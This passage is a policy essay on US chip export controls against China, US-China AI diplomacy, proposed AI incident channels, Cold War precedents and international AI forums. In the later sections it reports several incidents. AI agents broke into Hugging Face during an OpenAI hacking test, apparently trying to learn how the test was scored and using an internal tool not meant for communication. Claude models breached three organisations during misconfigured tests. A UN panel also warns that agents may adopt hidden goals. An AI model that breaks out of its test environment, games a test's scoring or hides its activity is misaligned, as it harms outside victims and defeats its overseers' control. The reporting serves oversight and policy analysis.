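Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its using less training compute than its leading competitors. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports similar caution among Chinese experts in January 2026. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within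 three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute, while American competitors could use theirs for research. Such complaints may be partly tactical, though a company has little obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

None of this establishes how the controls affected the lag, because we can't observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy chips freely. A lag of seven months means the controls worked if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up by now, but it means the controls did nothing for the American lead if the lag would have been the same without them. Comparing over time doesn't help much. The benchmark gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and has clearly narrowed under the controls, but Chinese developers still had chip stockpiles while it narrowed,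 and differences in scores also shrink when the best models approach 100%.

### What the controls did to companies

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists with companies of similar size in the same industries. The affected suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to what market movements would have predicted. This was an average of $857 million per company, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, and after three years they had not made up for the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

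Chipmakers often argue that lost sales leave them less money to develop the next generation of technology. The study supports the claim about lost sales better than the claim about development, since the suppliers didn't significantly reduce their capital investment. The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not lost income. The study also covers Chinese organisations of all kinds, many of them unrelated to AI.

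Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and had about as many suppliers as before. Their existing suppliers from other countries also earned more. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure their quality. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing a Chinese company reduced its revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, which suggests that the substitutes were often inferior. The companies mostly survived, however, and measures of their solvency hardly changed.

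Albertson and his co-authors work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They acknowledge that they couldn't systematically see whether listed companies set up new affiliates to work around the controls, so a company that moved half its business to an unlisted affiliate would appear in their data to have shrunk by half. They also cite several studies that found listed companies doing more research and filing more patents. A 2007 American rule on goods for the Chinese military, for example, led affected Chinese importers to raise their research spending by about 50%. More research is what one would expect if the controls encourage substitution, though it doesn't guarantee better chips.

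### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics say that American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build what they would otherwise have bought. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* the next month that his company's individual chips were still a generation behind America's. He argued that Huawei could still get comparable results by connecting many chips and using better mathematics.

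The critics' best argument is that export controls help Huawei improve its software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers have spent years pushing its chips to their limits and exposing problems. The controls lead more Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. As Epoch AI explains, each of these developers helps Huawei find faults, and the improvements attract more developers. There are signs that this has begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

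Supporters of tighter controls answer that self-sufficiency is a long way off and that selling chips in the meantime would give away the advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, since three million H200s have over three times the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to believe, because if Huawei's output is nearly 4% of Nvidia's, a hundredfold increase would bring it to almost four times Nvidia's present level.

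Supporters of the controls would expect Chinese developers to keep choosing Nvidia chips whenever they can get them, and Huawei to struggle once its foreign parts run out. Critics would expect Chinese buyers to lose interest in Nvidia, and Huawei to get closer to it each year. So far, developers' behaviour fits the supporters' view. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the rated computing power of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects it to have more than seventeen times as much in 2027. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, but only after the American government had stopped Nvidia from selling the H20.

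The H200 poses a problem for both supporters and critics of the controls. Chinese companies have bought few of these chips since BIS eased its licence policy in January 2026, partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases. Critics can fairly say that the controls led Beijing to avoid depending on American chips. But they propose selling China more chips to keep it dependent, which can't work if Beijing limits what its companies buy.

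Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and the fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either earlier round. The controls probably made this effort larger and more urgent, but they also took away machines and memory that would have made it succeed sooner. For this decade, the second effect looks bigger. The period after 2030 is much less certain, because China's memory makers are expanding quickly and its toolmakers are gaining customers. Even on an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

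### Retaliation and the truce

China has responded to American controls by restricting materials that American companies need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on memory, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and some carmakers outside China soon had to stop production for lack of magnets. This was the background to Lutnick's remark about trading chips for materials.

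On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule known to lawyers as the Affiliates Rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that it would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any company that listed companies own by half or more. This would stop listed companies from avoiding the restrictions by buying through such subsidiaries. On 9 October China replied with much broader rules on rare earths, which in effect copied the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea at the end of the month.

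The resulting truce took effect in November. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October rules and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It also promised to end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. The White House called the general licences a "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023, which is too generous because China can stop issuing the licences.

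In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to that date, and China extended the suspension of its rare earth rules to the same date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later said that the November rule on remote access violated understandings between the two presidents. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

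China showed in 2025 that it could make the United States back down. BIS had to shelve the Affiliates Rule within six weeks, and Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20. But China didn't get the main chip controls lifted, and a year later it couldn't prevent a new one. Each government has been able to make the other suspend its latest measure but not lift its older ones. As a bargaining tool, the American controls have mostly won relief from Chinese restrictions, some of which were retaliation for the controls.

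China's rare earth restrictions work faster than the American chip controls, because a factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a country without new AI chips can keep using the ones it has. But China has a lot to lose from a prolonged conflict. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China badly needs to stop further American controls and that restricting rare earths again would destroy the truce.

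China's hold over materials may also weaken each time China restricts them, because restrictions can spur innovation elsewhere. Critics make the same argument against American chip controls. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan, industries outside China that depended on them innovated more and exported more, according to research that Albertson and colleagues cite. Yet China still refines most of the world's rare earths, so fifteen years of seeking substitutes and other suppliers haven't ended the dependence on China.

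## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have been discussing the dangers of AI while restricting each other's supplies of chips and minerals, but they have no treaty on the subject. Most of what they have agreed appears in readouts, the accounts of a meeting that each government publishes separately. The other side doesn't sign a readout, so comparing the two versions is often the best way to find out what both governments accept.

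### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government announced a commitment. That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they did not hold one before Biden left office.

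Biden and Xi made one clear commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published it. GZERO Media reports that China had resisted making such a declaration until then.

The Lima statement is the best documented US-China statement on AI, but it is narrow. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still interpret the radar data and issue a warning of incoming missiles, which the president might have only minutes to question.

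The record of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 is thinner. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) compares the two governments' readouts, and AI isn't among its main findings. But Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits. The presidents probably agreed in Beijing to keep talking, but the wording available for comparison dates from four months later.

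### The Washington summit

Before Xi's state visit in September 2026, Trump wrote that "super intelligence" (SI), his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House's words below come from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese ones from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026):

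| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

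The two versions match closely enough to show a real agreement. But neither explains who would staff the channel or what counts as an incident, and both refer to the "next" meeting of the dialogue without describing an earlier one.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". China's foreign ministry didn't confirm this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter in practice because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people at almost everything. Read literally, the term "SI incident" may not cover anything that has happened so far.

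The governments also disagree about whether safety should limit the pace of development. Trump said that weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has argued for fitting the brakes before setting off. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls.

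A few days later, a foreign journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese, because Washington prefers narrow warning systems while Beijing wants broad rules. Spokesman Guo Jiakun didn't dispute this. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to use the dialogue with the United States, according to etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

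### The Shenzhen understanding

The claim that the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 produced an understanding on military AI is bolder but less well supported. Its main source is a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in two different ways. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched" without human involvement.

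Many warships have automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without anyone approving each shot. Bessent's first version would seem to forbid this, while the second would allow it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in Lima. For example, an officer who takes one minute to approve a hundred targets picked by an AI system is involved but has little control.

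As reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's call for AI to stay "under human control" doesn't mention military operations. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He didn't say what the guardrails were. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

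Both governments accept human control as a principle, but the evidence for the rule about major military operations comes from what American officials said afterwards. The Korea Times interpreted the "next exchange" promised in September as the Shenzhen meeting. If that is right, the presidents held the dialogue's first session in the same hour that they discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

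### What talks can do without a treaty

Dialogue can help when both governments would rather avoid an accident than gain from one, even though it can't force either to do anything. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that none was coming. The call was useful without requiring either side to give up a weapon or accept an inspection.

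Talks about AI could correct similar mistakes. A government that sees a rival's laboratory suddenly stop publishing, for example, may wrongly conclude that the laboratory has made a military breakthrough. Experts can also agree on definitions, which are still missing, as the dispute over "super intelligence" shows. They can exchange methods for testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but they have to be careful about which details they share, because a test for dangerous abilities can also teach people how to produce those abilities.

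Notifying the other side of incidents is the most concrete use, and events in 2026 made it more urgent. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

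Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These cases are hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim, which Frudd quotes, that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models".

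If American AI agents had broken into the computers of a port in Shanghai instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American servers, and for a week nobody at the responsible company could have told them it was an accident. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li gives models that escape their test environments as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. Li, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, proposes early warnings, incident notification and red lines for dangerous behaviour.

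### How an AI incident channel would have to work

The Washington agreement leaves nearly all the practical questions open. In the Shanghai example, an American company would know first. It would have to tell its own government quickly, and the government would need an office staffed at all hours and allowed to call Beijing without a long argument between departments. China would need the same. The channel between the governments would be of little use if companies kept quiet for fear of lawsuits.

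The two governments would also have to agree on when to call. If the threshold were too low, the office would spend its time on chatbot fraud. A sensible minimum might be that an AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, or has escaped its developer's control and could plausibly enter them. The caller shouldn't wait for certainty, because that can take a long time, as OpenAI's investigation shows.

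The other side needs to know which systems the agents reached, which internet addresses they used, whether they are still running and how to stop them. It doesn't need the model itself. Even this limited disclosure can reveal an unknown software flaw that intelligence services want to keep for their own use, so officials will be tempted to say too little.

A caller also has to be believed. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that the intrusion was an accident at 20%, so the odds are 1 to 4. It expects Washington to call after 80% of accidents, but also after 20% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. After a call, the odds of an accident are:

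(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1

That is an even chance. If Washington would call just as often after a deliberate attack, the call would tell Beijing nothing. But suppose the caller also provides a full list of the addresses the agents used, which a spy agency would do after only 5% of its attacks. The odds become 0.25 × 16 = 4 to 1, or 80%. (The percentages are invented, but they show why a call with checkable details is worth much more than a reassurance.)

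### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A second, tougher message arrived before they had answered the first. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a direct link and opened it on 30 August 1963.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The designers chose text because an interpreter on the phone can easily mistake a word or a tone. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Operators tested the line every hour, and the agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

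The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. But the hotline did not guarantee honest answers. When President Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered plainly false.

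A US-China channel for AI could copy the Washington-Moscow hotline's hourly tests and the duty to deliver messages. That hotline connected the people who knew what was going on, because only a president or a general secretary could order a nuclear attack. In an AI accident, the person who knows what is going on may be an engineer in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other at close range, and pilots flew low over each other's ships. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past an American aircraft carrier. Both navies feared that a captain would mistake a manoeuvre for an attack.

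The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972 to set rules for how their ships behave near each other. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships watching others must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Each navy reports collisions and other incidents through the other's naval attaché, and the two meet every year to review them.

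The agreement sets no limit on how many ships either side has or where they may sail, and no minimum distance between them. That made it easy to accept, and little verification was needed because captains could see what the other ship was doing. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, called it "a quiet success for arms control" in 1985. The annual meetings continued even after the invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts. The navies probably deserve much of the credit because they discussed complaints privately and as fellow professionals. But the rules didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

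The closest equivalent for AI would be rules about testing. For example, laboratories could agree to keep hacking tests off the open internet and to mark their agents' traffic so that a victim could identify it. But a rival can't watch a test the way a ship's captain can watch a destroyer, so these rules would depend much more on each government supervising its own companies.

### When nobody answers

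The United States and China already have military communication lines, including a telephone link between their defence ministries that they agreed on in 2008. These haven't worked well in crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. In February 2023 the Pentagon requested a call just after shooting down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the line had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

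Part of the reason is that Chinese officers may not be free to speak until the political leadership has decided what happened. Beijing also withholds contact as a protest. It cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the presidents didn't agree to restore them until November 2023. Some Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which they want to discourage. According to CBS News, the September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, so both governments evidently consider the existing arrangements inadequate.

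An AI channel might work better if civilian computer security teams ran it. They could exchange internet addresses and advice on how to stop an agent without deciding who was to blame, and they would be in regular contact over smaller cases. A serious incident would still need to involve political leaders, and the old problem could then return.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the ground?

In track 2 talks, experts without official authority can discuss ideas that diplomats aren't ready to propose. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began such a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Its participants, who included retired officers and former officials, discussed keeping AI out of nuclear decisions years before the Lima meeting. They also worked on a common glossary, because the two sides often used the same English word for different things.

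The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

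Governments later adopted some similar ideas, though not necessarily because of the talks. The United States had made a promise about nuclear weapons in 2022 and publicly asked China to match it, which explains the Lima statement at least as well as the Brookings talks do. Xi's phrase about human control had already appeared in a Chinese government initiative in October 2023, before the scientists met in Beijing. Li's proposals closely resemble the scientists', though Li doesn't mention them. The talks have most likely given officials ready-made wording and a sense of what the other side might accept, which would be useful but rarely shows up in public documents.

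### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing uses talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that Xi emphasised stable relations in May to gain "time and strategic space" and to forestall new tariffs and export controls. That is plausible as a judgement about the whole relationship. But talks give China more time only if the United States delays action because of them. The AI dialogue evidently hadn't stopped new controls, since BIS announced its remote access rule in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

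A related worry is that the United States rewards bad faith by treating attendance at talks as an achievement. This is a fair criticism of broad statements about human control, which require no concessions and can't be checked, but it applies less to an incident channel. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory hacks an American hospital and Beijing says nothing, the United States will have learned that the channel has failed while giving up very little.

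Chinese officials object that Washington can't ask for cooperation while tightening the chip rules. According to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI on the day of the November announcement, when asked about the supply chain declaration that the United States had just signed with nine others. Bessent replies that competition has nothing to do with keeping humans involved in military operations. History partly supports him, since CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union was in force throughout the years when the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were working.

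China, however, has been more willing than the Soviet Union was to suspend contacts in protest. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the chip rule, but Xi was the host and wanted the trade truce to last. If the two governments want the incident channel to survive the next quarrel, they should agree in advance not to close it in retaliation.

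## What have the AI summits, the United Nations and AI treaties produced?

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out every other country. Since 2023, most governments have joined at least one wider forum on AI. These forums differ in who belongs and in what, if anything, binds the members:

| Forum | Who belongs | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Nothing |
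| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing |
| G7 and OECD reporting scheme | Companies that volunteer | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Its findings don't bind states |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and other signatories, 29 in all | A founding agreement, but no known limits on AI |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | A treaty, with exemptions for security and defence |
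| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to an older weapons treaty | That treaty, which has no specific rules on autonomous weapons |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed the summit's declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. They agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and promised to identify shared risks together.

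At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out at what point a model's risks become severe. China attended but didn't sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and access. About 60 states, including France, India and China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and trustworthy AI, but the United States and Britain refused. People briefed on the American decision complained that the text didn't distinguish between democratic and authoritarian uses of AI, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*. Britain said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough.

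Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, this time including the United States, Britain and China. But the declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. American support returned partly because signatories had to commit to less. The growing number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of progress on safety, and the summits' by-products matter more than their declarations.

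### What the companies promised

In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

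By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework in 2025. That is a better record than one might expect from a promise with no penalty for breaking it, though xAI had only a draft in time for the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for the final version. Each company also chose its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

The companies had also promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report on it weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments set no deadline for such reports, so neither side could prove its case.

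### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises existing research and identifies where experts disagree, but doesn't recommend policies. According to *Time*, the United States declined to back the second edition.

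There is some evidence that officials use the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed discussion in which experts credited the report and a newer UN one with getting different forums to discuss similar risks. They also said that the report's main categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. The speakers are anonymous, so outsiders can't ask them for details. But if they are right, the report has influenced the Chinese government, which rarely signs Western texts on AI safety.

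### The safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in 2023. In August 2024, the American institute signed non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Ten institutes and similar offices formed an international network that November.

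By mid-2025 the network had run three rounds of joint tests. In the first, several institutes gave the same tests to Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters because governments will need to get the same score for the same model if they ever agree to act when a model reaches a certain score. In later rounds, the institutes tested models in several languages and tested AI agents.

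The US government then began to avoid the word "safety". The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The British institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, but in 2026 it lost access to some of the models it was meant to test. In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates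 UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had changed its mind, but the White House didn't immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. Asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

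British testers had access to AI models because companies chose to give it and the US government didn't object. No treaty or British law guaranteed it. A US executive order of June 2026 similarly asks developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, but this is also voluntary.

### The G7 and OECD scheme

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has asked companies to answer a common questionnaire on how they find and manage risks. It publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare. About 20 organisations filed reports in the first round.

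Nobody checks whether the answers are true. Governments updated the scheme in May 2026 to draw on more sources of data, which could help. But Tanner and colleagues point out that when G7 leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in Évian in June, their final texts didn't mention the scheme.

### The UN's scientific panel

UN members agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, in resolution A/RES/79/325, without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

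The obvious model for the AI panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the two work differently. Governments help decide what the IPCC studies, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, can publish shorter briefs in between, and does not need governments to approve what it writes.

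Governments disagreed over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it and negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments on all sides wanted to protect the panel from the industry.

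The IPCC's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI, because its reports would describe models that nobody uses any more. But the slower process lets governments approve each summary line by line, so they can't easily dismiss it later. Any government can dismiss the AI panel's findings as the opinion of 40 people. The IPCC's reports also feed into negotiations under a climate treaty, and AI has no equivalent.

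The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its main warning is that safeguards aren't keeping pace with what AI can do. For example, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The report also documents links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health. It describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

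In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls its report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. This slightly overstates its novelty, since Bengio had already led two editions of the International AI Safety Report. But the UN report covers more subjects, including jobs, culture and human rights, and its authors come from every region. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they didn't want to politicise the evidence.

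The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, deals with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents communicated through an internal software tool not meant for this, and their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory for the first time: a misaligned goal (one the developers didn't intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

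The brief offers two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it isn't predicting a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The panel published within ten weeks of the attack, far faster than the IPCC could have. But it can't demand records from a company, so it depends on what OpenAI and outside investigators disclose.

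### The Geneva dialogue

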